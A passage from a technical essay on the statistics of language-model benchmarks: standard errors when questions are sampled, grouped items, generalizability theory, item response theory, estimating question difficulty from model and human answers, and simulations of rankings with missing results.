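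The gap between 4.2 and 4.6 is small, but it grows when the tester asks each question several times and averages the answers, because repetition reduces only the luck in answering.

| Answers per item | Standard error, same 100 items | Standard error, new random 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 points | 4.6 points |
| 10 | 1.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.9 points |

Running a benchmark ten times and reporting the spread of the ten scores therefore measures only the quantity in the middle column. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, complains that leading evaluations do this and so ignore the sampling of questions.

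Making the model less random doesn't help either. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the tester makes the model always choose its more probable answer, every chance becomes 0 or 1. This removes the luck in answering but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The standard error from a single run stays the same, and repeating the questions can no longer reduce it.

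All these figures measure how far a score may lie from the model's average over the pool. A forecast of the next score must also allow for luck in the second set, which multiplies the error by √2. If a model scores 69% on one random set of 100 items, a 95% range for its score on another set of 100 is about 56% to 82%.

Differences between models' scores are easier to predict if both models take the same items. Suppose a second model has an ability of 1.5 and an expected score of 77%. The standard error of the difference is 6.2 points if each model takes its own random set and 5.8 if they share one. The gain is small because most of the noise comes from random variation in the answers, which sharing items doesn't reduce. Averaging ten answers per item lowers the two errors to 3.0 and 1.9 points, so sharing items helps more when answers are averaged. Wang's estimates for HumanEval, a set of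 164 programming problems, show the same interaction. The standard error of a difference between two typical models is about 6 points with separate question sets and single answers, and 1 to 2 points with shared questions and averaged answers.

The formula also needs a fair number of questions. A model that gets 20 out of 20 right has s = 1 and so a standard error of zero, as if it were certain to answer every new question correctly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. It recommends the Wilson interval, an old correction for proportions, or a Bayesian interval. For 20 out of 20, a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely runs from 84% to just under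 100%.

### Questions that come in groups

Many benchmarks draw questions in batches, such as ten questions about one passage of text. If a passage is hard, all ten are likely to be hard, so the tester has drawn fewer independent items than the total number. If the 100 items in the example come from ten passages, and the items within each passage are all easy or all hard, the luck in answering still averages out over 100 items, but the luck in the draw averages out over only ten passages. The standard error then rises from 4.6 points to 7.3.

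Survey statisticians have a formula for this, the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between results on two items in the same group. In the example, ρ is 0.036/0.214, or 0.17, and the design effect is 2.5, so the 100 items estimate the average about as precisely as 40 independent ones would.

Grouping of questions affects the standard error much more on some benchmarks than on others. Miller found that accounting for groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied a more extreme case, GSM-Symbolic, whose developers generated many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation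 of 2.7 points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the score for the whole pool only about half the time.

Software tasks from the same code repository were much less alike. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from 12 repositories, the standard deviation for 40 tasks rose from 7.1 points for a random selection to 9.0 when all 40 came from two repositories. Earlier systems' results can also help show how well a plain average will apply to new questions. Qiu used the results of ten earlier systems to predict the typical increase in standard deviation for 119 others to within 3%, except when all 40 tasks came from a single repository.

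When there are only a few groups, the usual correction becomes unreliable, because a handful of passages is too few to estimate well how much passages differ. A hierarchical model addresses this by estimating the groups together. It assumes that their averages come from a common distribution and pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, most strongly for groups with the fewest items. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, a Bayesian model of this kind was the only method that kept roughly the right coverage at every sample size. The UK AI Security Institute has released software for such models, described in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that, with these models, estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount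 of data than with resampling of whole groups. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses similar models to end a test once the interval is narrow enough.

### Generalizability theory

Treating questions as a sample is an old idea in psychometrics. In a 1953 research bulletin, *The Standard Errors of Various Test Statistics When the Items Are Sampled*, Lord imagined many forms of one test, each a random sample of items from a common pool. In 1955, in *Sampling Fluctuations Resulting from the Sampling of Test Items*, he gave the standard error of one examinee's score, for x right answers out of n, as √(x(n − x)/(n − 1)) items. Miller's general formula reduces to exactly this when items are scored right or wrong, so the error bar now recommended for language models is about seventy years old and comes from the classical tradition. The psychologist Lee Cronbach, in a final paper quoted in the handbook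 *Educational Measurement* (2026), credited Lord with getting psychometricians to write about the sampling of items as well as of people.

Cronbach and two colleagues developed the idea into generalizability theory in 1963. Brennan explains in the primer *Generalizability Theory* that CTT has one error term, which generalizability theory splits by source. In the simplest design, every model answers every item, and each result is the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the model, an effect of the item and a remainder. In the invented table of models A to D and items 1 to 6, models account for 16% of the variance, items for 20% and the remainder for 64%.

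How much of this counts as error depends on the use of the score. If all four models take the same new set and it happens to be hard, all their scores fall together and the ranking survives. For ranking, only the remainder is error, and averaging over six items gives a generalizability coefficient of

16 / (16 + 64/6) = 0.6,

the same value as coefficient alpha. For a claim such as "this model solves 69% of problems like these", a hard draw is an error too. The coefficient then falls to 16 / (16 + 84/6), or 0.53. Lord's formula gives this larger, "absolute" kind of error, as Lee notes in *A Multinomial Error Model*.

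The reliability coefficient also improves the forecast. Model A scored 83%, but the top scorer in a group probably had some luck, so the best prediction for its score on a new set is closer to the group's average of 50%. In the 1920s the psychometrician Truman Kelley proposed multiplying the score's distance from the average by the reliability, which here gives a prediction of 50 + 0.6 × 33, or about 70%. CTT therefore includes a theory of prediction for tests drawn from the same pool.

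Further sources of error can enter in the same way, and some of them do not shrink as the test gets longer. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 grades that language models, acting as judges, gave to the answers of other AI systems. Some judges favour some systems. With a single judge this favouritism affects every item alike, so the coefficient has a ceiling:

variance between systems / (variance between systems + variance from judges favouring particular systems).

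For MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the ceiling was 0.60 when Anand sampled from nine judges and 0.80 when he left out three that few testers would choose today. Adding judges can raise the ceiling, but adding questions can't. Asking judges to pick the better of two answers instead of grading them almost removed the problem, raising the ceiling to 0.99. Benchmarks with an answer key have no such judges, but their scores can still depend on how the tester presents the questions.

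A benchmark can itself be treated as a sample from a population of benchmarks. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analyses five models on four safety benchmarks, each run with four scaffolds, the software through which a model receives its task. About 59% of the variance came from models doing relatively better on some benchmarks than on others, and the coefficient for generalising to other benchmarks and scaffolds was only 0.25. That estimate is very rough because there were only five models, and its 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.88. Still, the low figure illustrates how an average can be precise for one pool of questions but predict performance on another pool poorly.

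### The true score belongs to a test

If the model of ability 1 takes a new set in which every item has a difficulty of 2, its chance of success on each item is 0.269, so its expected score is 27%. The tester could not have predicted this drop from the old score of 69% or from the standard error of 4.6 points, which covers only random draws from the old pool.

This does not contradict CTT, because a set of much harder items is not parallel to the old set. The model's true score is 69% on the old set and 27% on the harder one.

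| Test | Ability 0 | Ability 1 | Ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items of difficulty −1 | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Half −1, half 1 | 50% | 69% | 84% |
| All items of difficulty 2 | 12% | 27% | 50% |

Two models that score 69% on different benchmarks can also score very differently on the next benchmark. A model of ability 0 would score 69% on items of difficulty −0.8 but 12% on the items of difficulty 2, less than half the score of the model of ability 1.

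*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a score depends on the prompts and the rule for extracting the answer from the model's output, as well as on the questions. Changing the order of the options can also alter results on multiple-choice questions. All of these are therefore part of the test, and changing any of them may change the true score.

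Any forecast from an average score therefore depends mostly on the assumption that questions are drawn at random. Developers usually write or collect their questions, and there is no list of all possible questions to draw from. A tester can make the assumption roughly true by setting aside a random part of a large collection. The assumption is plainly false for next year's edition of a benchmark, whose questions are chosen because current models fail them.

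### One given question

Even within the same pool, an average is a poor forecast for a single item. A tester who has only the average must predict 0.69 for all 100 items in the example. A common measure of such forecasts is the squared error, (y − 0.69)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its expected value over the items is 0.214, which splits into the same two parts as before. Chance in the answers accounts for 0.177, which would remain even if the tester knew every probability exactly. The other 0.036 is the spread of the probabilities around 0.69, which the average doesn't capture.

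| Prediction | Expected squared error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 for every item | 0.214 | 0.50 |
| 0.88 for easy items, 0.50 for hard ones | 0.177 | 0.72 |

The AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random success above a random failure, counting ties as half. A constant prediction therefore has an AUC of exactly 0.5. Knowing the exact probabilities raises it only to 0.72, because the outcome is unpredictable when a model has an even chance on a hard item.

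Two other ways of scoring predictions can mislead. A tester who predicts "right" for every item is correct 69% of the time, and one who knows all the probabilities can do no better, because the model is at least as likely to be right as wrong on every item. The hit rate therefore shows none of the value of knowing the difficulties. Pooling several models can have the opposite effect and overstate how well predictions distinguish items. If we add a model of ability −1, whose expected score is 31%, and predict each model's own average on every item, the AUC over the combined answers is 0.69, although neither average can tell one item from another. The AUC is that high because the averages separate the strong model from the weak one.

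How much the average misses depends on how much of the variation in results is between questions and how much is within each question. This split can differ between sets with the same average. NIST describes two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, on which a group of models averaged about 83%. Results on "Penguins in a Table" were more consistent for each question and varied more between questions than results on "Formal Fallacies". Knowing which question comes next therefore helps more in predicting the result on the penguin task.

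### What IRT adds for calibrated items

IRT can use the differences between items if other models have already answered them. The analyst takes the model's 69 right answers on 100 items of known difficulty and finds the ability at which the expected score is 69%, which is about 1. The standard error of that estimate is 1/√(Σ P(1 − P)), summed over the 100 items, or 0.24. The analyst can then put this ability into the curve of any other calibrated item to predict the model's chance of answering it correctly. That chance is 0.88 for an item of difficulty −1, 0.5 for one of difficulty 1 and 0.27 for one of difficulty 2, whether or not the model has seen the item.

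The forecast for the hard items is therefore 27%, with a 95% range for the expected score of 19% to 37% if the difficulties are exact. The plain average was off by 42 points. This is the strongest form of the argument against averages, because the old and new scores differ greatly and IRT connects them through an ability that is not specific to either test.

The prediction depends on good calibration. If the new items' real difficulty is 1.5 but the analyst has estimated it as 2, the model will score 38% instead of the predicted 27%. The difficulties also have to be on one scale. If one group of models has taken the old items and a different group the new ones, and the analyst sets zero at each group's own average, a difficulty of 2 means different things in the two sets. To link the sets, some models must take both, or both groups must take some of the same items. Performance on both sets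 must also depend on the same ability.

Testers can also use other models' results without IRT. If many earlier models took both sets, and those that scored about 69% on the old one scored about 27% on the new one, a tester can predict about 27% for a new model that scored about 69% on the old set. IRT is more flexible because it can forecast the score on any selection of calibrated items, including one that no model has yet taken as a set.

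### New items under IRT

This advantage disappears for an item that no model has answered. The analyst estimates difficulties by maximising the probability of the response matrix, which does not depend on the new item's difficulty, b, so every value of b fits the data equally well. At ability 1, a difficulty of −3 gives a 98% chance of success and a difficulty of 5 gives 2%, and the analyst cannot tell which is right from any number of answers to other items.

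An analyst can get further by assuming that the new item comes from the same pool. The IRT forecast is then the average of the curve over the pool's difficulties, (0.881 + 0.5)/2, or 0.69, which is the same as the plain average. Accordingly, *Beyond Scores* (2026), which predicts answers on one mathematics benchmark from results on another, lists an AUC of 0.5 for both the average and IRT with a single ability.

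The difficulty therefore has to come from outside the matrix. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026) similarly argues that predicting results on unseen questions requires separating the models' abilities from the questions' characteristics.

The outside information has to be quite accurate to improve the forecasts much. Suppose an expert sorts new items from the example's pool into easy and hard, and is right about four in five of each kind. The best forecasts are then 0.80 for items the expert calls easy and 0.58 for items the expert calls hard, instead of the 0.88 and 0.50 that perfect sorting would give. These forecasts reduce the avoidable squared error by only 36%, from 0.036 to 0.023.

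## Why one model's answers cannot show how hard each question is

If no model has answered an item, any estimate of its difficulty has to come from outside the response matrix. Having answers from only one model is hardly better than having none.

### One row and too many unknowns

Suppose only model C, from the invented table of models A to D, took the six items. It got items 1, 2 and 6 right and the other three wrong. Under the Rasch model, the probability of this row depends only on the differences θ − b between C's ability and each item's difficulty. If we add 1 to C's ability and to all six difficulties, every difference stays the same, and so does the probability of the row. The row therefore can't show whether C is a strong model that took hard items or a weak model that took easy ones.

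Truong and Koyejo describe this shift for a full matrix, where it does little harm because the analyst can fix the scale's zero by convention. Fixing the zero isn't enough for a single row. With θ set to 0, six difficulties remain, each with only one answer to estimate it from. The probability of a right answer is 1 / (1 + exp(b)), which is 0.50 at a difficulty of 0, 0.88 at −2 and 0.98 at −4. This probability keeps rising as b falls, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of b after a right answer goes to minus infinity. After a wrong answer, it goes to plus infinity.

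| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C's result | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Difficulty estimated from C alone | −∞ | −∞ | +∞ | +∞ | +∞ | −∞ |
| Proportion correct, all four models | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The estimates add no information to the row of answers. Item 6 gets the same difficulty as item 1, although all four models solved item 1 and only C solved item 6. A Bayesian prior can make the estimates finite, but a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gives −0.40 for every item C got right and +0.40 for every item it got wrong. There are still only two values, and the prior determines their size.

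The missing information lies in the disagreements between models. Take two items and count only the models that solved exactly one of them. Under the Rasch model,

P(first right, second wrong) / P(first wrong, second right) = exp(b₂ − b₁),

and ability cancels out. If 30 models solved only the first item and 10 solved only the second, the estimated difference in difficulty is ln 3, or 1.1. Models that solved both items or neither contribute nothing. A single model supplies at most one such case, which makes the ratio one to zero and the estimated difference infinite.

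This calculation is the smallest case of conditional maximum likelihood. Truong and Koyejo contrast it with joint estimation, which fits all abilities and difficulties together. On a short test, joint estimates of difficulty stay wrong however many models are tested. With two items, joint estimation gives exactly twice the correct difference in difficulty, 2.2 instead of 1.1. The error is small on a benchmark of more than 100 items, where the number and choice of models matter much more than the estimation method.

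### Asking one model the same question many times

A tester with only one model can still repeat the questions. If the model succeeds in 40 of 50 attempts at one item and 10 of 50 at another, the first is clearly easier for that model. If the Rasch model held exactly, this would also settle the matter for every other model. The log-odds of success equal θ − b, so log-odds of 1.39 and −1.39 would put the two items 2.8 units apart in difficulty. But real models have strengths and gaps of their own. A more realistic equation for a model's log-odds on an item is

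log-odds = θ − b + g,

where g is the model's peculiar strength or weakness on that item. Repetition measures the left-hand side ever more precisely but cannot separate b from g.

One model's answers also cannot show an item's discrimination, which describes how success changes with ability, because a single model has only one ability. Under the 2PL, the log-odds of success are a(θ − b). A value of −1 fits an item with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty one unit above the model's ability, or an item with a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty half a unit above it.

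Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, ran four open models 50 times on each question from four benchmarks. With 50 attempts, the standard error of a success rate is at most 7 percentage points, which is small enough to rank the questions roughly for one model. They then picked out 18 school mathematics problems that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model nearly always got wrong, with fairly consistent answers. They checked these by hand and found that eight were mislabelled or ambiguous and the other ten were sound. The model's success rate was close to zero in both groups, so the rate alone could not separate flawed questions from hard ones.

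Zhang and colleagues nevertheless prefer a measure of difficulty specific to one model, because a question that is easy for one model may be hard for another. They are right if a developer wants to know where a particular model does badly, but using that measure to judge other models causes problems.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) provide a good test of this in *NOLLI*, where they built a benchmark of English and Korean puzzles and used one model, Gemini 3 Flash, to set the difficulty levels. For most tasks, they adjusted the puzzle generator until that model solved about 75% of the easy puzzles, 50% of the medium ones and 25% of the hard ones. The order carried over fairly well to other models. Accuracy fell from easy to hard in 255 of 300 combinations of a model and a task.

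One model's score on a set of puzzles was a poor guide to another's. Gemini 3 Flash solved 51% of the English cipher puzzles and 55% of the Korean ones, which require splitting Korean syllables into letters. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 74% of the English ciphers but only 6% of the Korean ones, and Qwen3.5-27B solved none of the Korean ones. A tester with only Gemini's results would have thought the two sets were about equally hard.

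One model's behaviour can still hint at how hard a question is for other models if the tester records more than whether its answers are right. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, gave eight models 500 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks, HARP and E2H-AMC, and defined a problem's difficulty as the share of models that failed it. They also reworded each problem in seven ways and recorded how often a model's answers to the rewordings disagreed. This inconsistency had an average rank correlation with the other models' failure rate of 0.53 on HARP and 0.56 on E2H-AMC.

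A single answer is much less reliable. Qwen3-8B failed a problem about √(x + 2) = 2 that seven of the eight models solved, yet it got all seven rewordings right. It also solved a problem about complex numbers that six of the eight failed, but got only two of the seven rewordings right. Ranking the two problems by its original answers would have made the easier one look harder.

### How many models are enough

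If the analyst already knows the abilities of N models, the standard error of an item's difficulty b under the Rasch model is 1/√(Σ P(1 − P)). This is the same formula as for an ability, but summed over models instead of items. The standard error is smallest, at 2/√N, when every model has an even chance (P = 1/2) of answering the item correctly.

| Number of models | Abilities equal to the item's difficulty | Abilities two units away | Abilities three units away |
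|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 1.49 |
| 65 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

An error of 0.63 turns a true chance of 50% into a forecast of 35% or 65%, while an error of 0.10 moves it by 2.5 points. Comparing two items multiplies the error by √2, so with ten models, two difficulties must differ by about 1.8 units before the analyst can be confident which item is harder. In practice the abilities are unknown too, so the real errors are at least this large, and simulations can show how much larger.

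Ten models may be enough to score an eleventh and still be far too few to rank the questions by difficulty. If the errors are independent across 100 questions, an error of 0.63 in each difficulty moves a new model's estimated ability by only about 0.06.

Estimating an item's discrimination takes more models, and they have to differ in ability. If the models' abilities follow a standard normal distribution, and an item has a true discrimination of 1 and a difficulty equal to their average ability, the standard error of the estimated discrimination is about 2.6/√N, where N is the number of models. That is 0.83 for 10 models, 0.33 for 65 and 0.13 for 400. With ten models, an analyst can hardly tell an ordinary item from one that doesn't discriminate.

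In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) fitted several IRT models to the results of 35 language models on 2,000 hard mathematics problems. With a weak prior, the 2PL predicted results less well than the simpler Rasch model, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.90. A prior that pulled the item properties towards a common average raised the 2PL's AUC to 0.90. Evidently, 35 models were too few to estimate the discriminations well without such a prior.

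They also added 400 artificial test-takers. A neural network trained on the 35 real models' answers generated half of them, and the other half came from random draws based on each item's proportion correct. The AUC of the Rasch model rose from 0.898 to 0.913, probably because the artificial answers smooth the estimates much as a prior does. But they contain no new observations, so an analyst who entered all 435 test-takers into the formula would report a standard error of 0.10, when the true figure with 35 real models is at least 0.34.

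### Items that every model passes or fails

If every model solves an item, the likelihood keeps rising as the difficulty falls, as it does with a single right answer, so the item has no finite estimate. Any number the software prints comes from the prior. The data give only a limit on the difficulty. If ten models of ability 0 all fail an item, its difficulty is at least 1.1, with 95% confidence. For 65 models the limit is 3.1, and for 400 it is 4.9. The true value could be anywhere above the limit. This is a problem for a new benchmark, because the items that all current models fail are the ones that will distinguish later models from one another.

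Questions that nearly every model answers correctly are common. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models four sets of exam questions. The share of questions that at least 90% of the models solved was 76% for the US medical licensing exam, 55% for the math part of the SAT (a US college admission test), 46% for the SAT's reading and writing part, and 36% for a set of Cambridge English reading questions. Even when two of the 21 models fail a question, the standard error of its estimated difficulty is at least 0.74.

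Truong and Koyejo discard questions that fewer than 30 models answered. That is a modest requirement, since 30 models estimate a question's difficulty with a standard error of at least 0.37, and give no finite estimate if they all answer correctly or all answer incorrectly.

### Related models and the choice of models

In the formula 2/√N, every model counts as separate evidence. But two fine-tuned versions of the same base model tend to fail the same questions more often than their abilities alone would imply, so the second adds less information. The design effect for questions grouped by passage also applies to models grouped by family. Suppose 65 models consist of 13 base models with five variants each, and results within a family correlate at 0.5 after allowing for ability. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5, or 3, so the 65 models count as about 22 and the standard error rises from 0.25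 to 0.43. Adding more variants of the same 13 base models could not raise the count above 26. This matters in practice, since 11 of the 35 models in *RIDE* belong to the Qwen family and two more are Qwen models retrained on the output of a DeepSeek model.

The choice of models matters more on some benchmarks than on others. Bao and colleagues split their eight models into two groups of four and ranked the problems by difficulty separately for each group. The two rankings correlated at 0.85 on E2H-AMC but only 0.52 on HARP. CTT's formula for the reliability of the two halves combined, 2r / (1 + r), where r is their correlation, gives about 0.92 for E2H-AMC and 0.68 for HARP, so the eight models together rank the E2H-AMC problems dependably but the HARP problems rather poorly.

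In CTT, the proportion correct also depends on the models' abilities. For a Rasch item of difficulty 1, it is 27% among models of ability 0 and 73% among models of ability 2. IRT can correct for this difference in ability, but not for unusual gaps that a group of models shares.

The students who take a school test come from a definite population, such as the eighth-graders of one country. Truong and Koyejo point out that the "population" of AI models is arbitrary, because it consists of whichever models researchers choose to evaluate.

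### Difficulties from human examinees

If the questions come from a school exam, the answers of human examinees can show how hard each question is. One model's answers are then enough to estimate its ability, because ability is the only unknown left.

Fang, Oberski and Nguyen did this in *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHmarking of Large Language Models against Human Populations* (2025), with 88 eighth-grade mathematics questions from TIMSS, an international study of school achievement. Students in 56 regions took the test in 2011, typically about 4,000 in each, and the organisers published the questions' IRT parameters. With samples this large, random error in the difficulties is negligible. Fang and colleagues gave the questions to four models that can read images, using 11 versions of the instructions, and marked the answers by hand following the official rules.

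GPT-4V ranked first by both percentage correct and IRT ability. Its lead over South Korea, the best region, was significant by percentage correct (p < 0.01) but not by IRT ability (p = 0.24), so the claim that the model surpassed every group of students depended on the scoring method. The two rankings were similar, although Hungary fell five places under IRT. Fang and colleagues expected this similarity because TIMSS had already screened its questions for quality.

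The significance tests treat the 11 runs as independent, which probably makes the model's margin of error too small. All the runs used the same 88 questions, so a gap in the model's knowledge can recur in every run.

*Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, by Taschetto and Fileto, applies the same idea to ENEM, Brazil's university entrance exam. The exam authorities score it with a 3PL model and publish the parameters. Taschetto and Fileto used those parameters to score ten language models on 358 questions from the 2022 and 2023 exams. Human candidates in their comparison group answered about 40% of the questions correctly. The table shows results for seven of the models.

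| Model | Accuracy | Ability from human-calibrated items |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94% | 2.74 |
| o1 | 92% | 2.25 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 75% | 1.27 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 1.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 1.20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% | 0.74 |

DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o have almost the same accuracy, but R1's estimated ability is 0.46 lower and close to that of GPT-4o mini, whose accuracy is 12 percentage points lower. R1 may have failed questions that are easy for students and discriminate well among them, in which case its accuracy overstates its ability. Or the difficulties measured on students may not apply to R1. The ability estimate cannot show which explanation is right, because it is calculated on the assumption that those difficulties do apply.

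The mathematics section suggests that the second explanation could be right. Llama 4 Maverick got 14 of the 44 questions right, and its ability estimate under the official parameters was −0.52. Llama 4 Scout got only 12 right, but its estimate was 0.92. Random guessing among five options would produce about nine right answers, so Scout's high estimate depends on a few questions that students found hard or that separated stronger students from weaker ones well.

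### Whether people and models find the same questions hard

The broad subjects that are hard for people and for models match to some extent. Mathematics was the hardest of ENEM's four sections for the human candidates, and nine of the ten models had their lowest accuracy there. The match is much weaker for single questions.

In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) compared 18 open models with students on 549 questions from NAEP, the US national school assessment, and 504 Cambridge English reading questions. Across questions, they correlated the probability that a model gave to the right option with the share of students who chose it. Correlations were highest on the easiest level of Cambridge questions, ranging from 0.32 to 0.56 across models. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. When they used NAEP's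 IRT parameters instead of the share of students, some correlations for fourth-grade history were negative, meaning that the models tended to give the right answer a higher probability on questions that students found harder. These are best-case results, because they had tuned each model's confidence on the same student data.

Part of this disagreement could be noise, because one model's answers are a noisy measure of how hard questions are for models in general. But the disagreement remains when models are pooled. Li and colleagues fitted a Rasch model to the results of their 21 models and compared the question difficulties with those from student trials. The rank correlations were 0.13 for the medical questions, 0.30 for SAT reading and writing, 0.31 for the Cambridge questions and 0.39 for SAT mathematics.

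Many of these questions were too easy for the models, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. Of the medical questions that students found hardest, 70% were solved by at least 90% of the models. The opposite pattern was rare, and in every set at most 1.3% of the questions that students found easiest were failed by most of the models.

Harder problems leave more room for models and humans to agree on which questions are difficult. Bao and colleagues compared their eight models' failure rates with difficulty labels derived from human results and found rank correlations of 0.35 on HARP and 0.54 on E2H-AMC. Noise in the models' rankings lowers these correlations, and CTT corrects for this by dividing them by the square root of the reliability. With reliabilities of 0.68 and 0.92, they rise to about 0.43 and 0.56. If the human labels are accurate, adding more models of the same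 kind would not bring the two rankings much closer together.

Human difficulties are therefore useful for placing a model among human candidates, but they are a weak guide to which questions it will fail. Fang and colleagues accept that tests validated only on people may not suit language models, and call for tests validated on models as well. One practical advantage of human difficulties is that they can be available before any model has answered the question. A model's own judgment of difficulty is not an obvious replacement, since *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) reports that GPT 5.4 tended to underestimate how hard questions were for students.

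## Simulations in which the true abilities are known

Nobody can directly observe a language model's true ability, so results from real models can't show whether a score recovers it. If accuracy and an IRT estimate rank two models differently, further testing may show that one ranking is more stable, but a stable ranking can still be wrong. Researchers therefore simulate data by choosing an ability for each simulated model and a difficulty for each item. They use a formula such as the 2PL to convert these into probabilities of a correct answer, then randomly generate right and wrong answers with those probabilities. Finally, they check how closely each score matches the chosen abilities.

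An analyst can draw many samples from a real response matrix, but the true parameters stay unknown, as the teaching module *Module 42 Simulation Studies in Psychometrics* (2025) points out. Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023) faced this limitation in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, which proposes an alternative to averages for leaderboards with missing scores. Their method ranks the systems within each task, calculates how often each system beats each of the others across all complete rankings that fit the observed ranks, and adds up the results. When they deleted scores from real leaderboards, this method's ranking usually changed less than the ranking by averages did. But the two methods agreed only weakly, with rank correlations of 0.17 to 0.36 on four leaderboards, and real data can't show which was closer to the true ranking.

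### Models that answer different items

Missing results matter because items differ in difficulty. Suppose models K and L both have ability 1 and model M has ability 0. The pool consists of Rasch items, half with difficulty −1 and half with difficulty 1. K and M take mostly easy items, while L takes mostly hard ones.

| | Ability | Easy items in its test | Success on easy items | Success on hard items | Accuracy on items taken | Accuracy on the whole pool |
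|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model K | 1 | 80% | 88% | 50% | 80% | 69% |
| Model L | 1 | 20% | 88% | 50% | 58% | 69% |
| Model M | 0 | 80% | 73% | 27% | 64% | 50% |

K and L do equally well on each kind of item, yet K's overall accuracy is more than 20 points higher. L also scores lower than M, although M is weaker on both kinds.

An analyst who knows which items are easy can correct this without IRT by averaging each model's success rate on easy items with its rate on hard ones. The last column shows the results. This correction fails if a model took only one kind of item, but IRT can still handle that case if enough other models took both kinds to link the two.

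### How far missing results distort a ranking

*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) measures the size of this effect in four simulated settings. Three are invented: drugs tried in different hospitals, self-driving systems in different road conditions, and security products against different attacks. In each, Kang assigned one weak system only to the easier tasks and one strong system mostly or only to the harder ones. Kang assigned tasks to the other systems at random, with at least two tasks per system and three systems per task.

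In the fourth setting, Kang gave 12 language models, from ELMo to DeBERTa, abilities based on their published scores. Kang then simulated their answers on eight tasks from GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark from 2018, with no results missing.

The 2PL generated the answers in all four settings, and each system attempted each of its tasks 200 to 1,000 times. Kang then ranked the systems twice, once by their plain averages and once by a fitted 2PL. The last two columns give the rank correlation with the true abilities, averaged over 20 simulated data sets, where 1 means a perfect ranking.

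| Setting | Systems and tasks | Results missing | Range of difficulties | Plain average | 2PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 12 and 8 | 0% | 1.6 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Drug trials | 10 and 6 | 35% | 2.5 | 0.922 | 0.996 |
| Self-driving | 10 and 6 | 40% | 2.5 | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Security products | 8 and 6 | 33% | 3.5 | 0.809 | 1.000 |

The GLUE result shows that averages can rank systems perfectly when the table is complete, even though the tasks' discriminations ran from 1.08 to 3.21. Under the 2PL, a more able system has a better chance on every task, so when all systems make 500 attempts at each of the same tasks, their averages will almost certainly be in the right order. Because the 2PL produced the answers here too, the result is not evidence about how real language models behave.

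Five of the eight security products were out of place, even though the correlation was 0.809. The second-best product fell to fifth and the third-best rose to first. All 20 data sets gave the same correlation, so the error came almost entirely from the pattern of gaps, not from luck in the answers.

Kang varied the share of missing results from 0 to 70% and the range of difficulties from 0.5 to 5, with ten systems, ten tasks and 100 attempts at each, and found no single point at which averages break down. The correlation for averages fell to 0.24 with 70% missing and the widest range of difficulties if the gaps depended on difficulty, but it never fell below 0.77 with random gaps. Over all the conditions with at least 40% missing, the mean correlation for averages was about 0.88 when the gaps depended on difficulty and 0.94 when they were random. The 2PL's correlation never fell below 0.993.

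Kang recommends IRT if more than 5% of the results are missing or if the difficulties differ widely. The second condition doesn't follow from the simulations, because with complete data the correlation for averages stayed above 0.95 at every range of difficulties.

On a single benchmark, every model usually answers every question, so this failure seldom arises, but it is a serious risk when someone combines benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. These data are sparser than any in Kang's simulations, and the gaps are unlikely to be random, because testers move on to harder benchmarks as models master the old ones. A plain average of the available scores could therefore make a recent model look worse than an older one. Ho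 and colleagues instead fitted a curve much like the 2PL, treating each benchmark as one item. They still think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have yet done well.

### The choice of generating model

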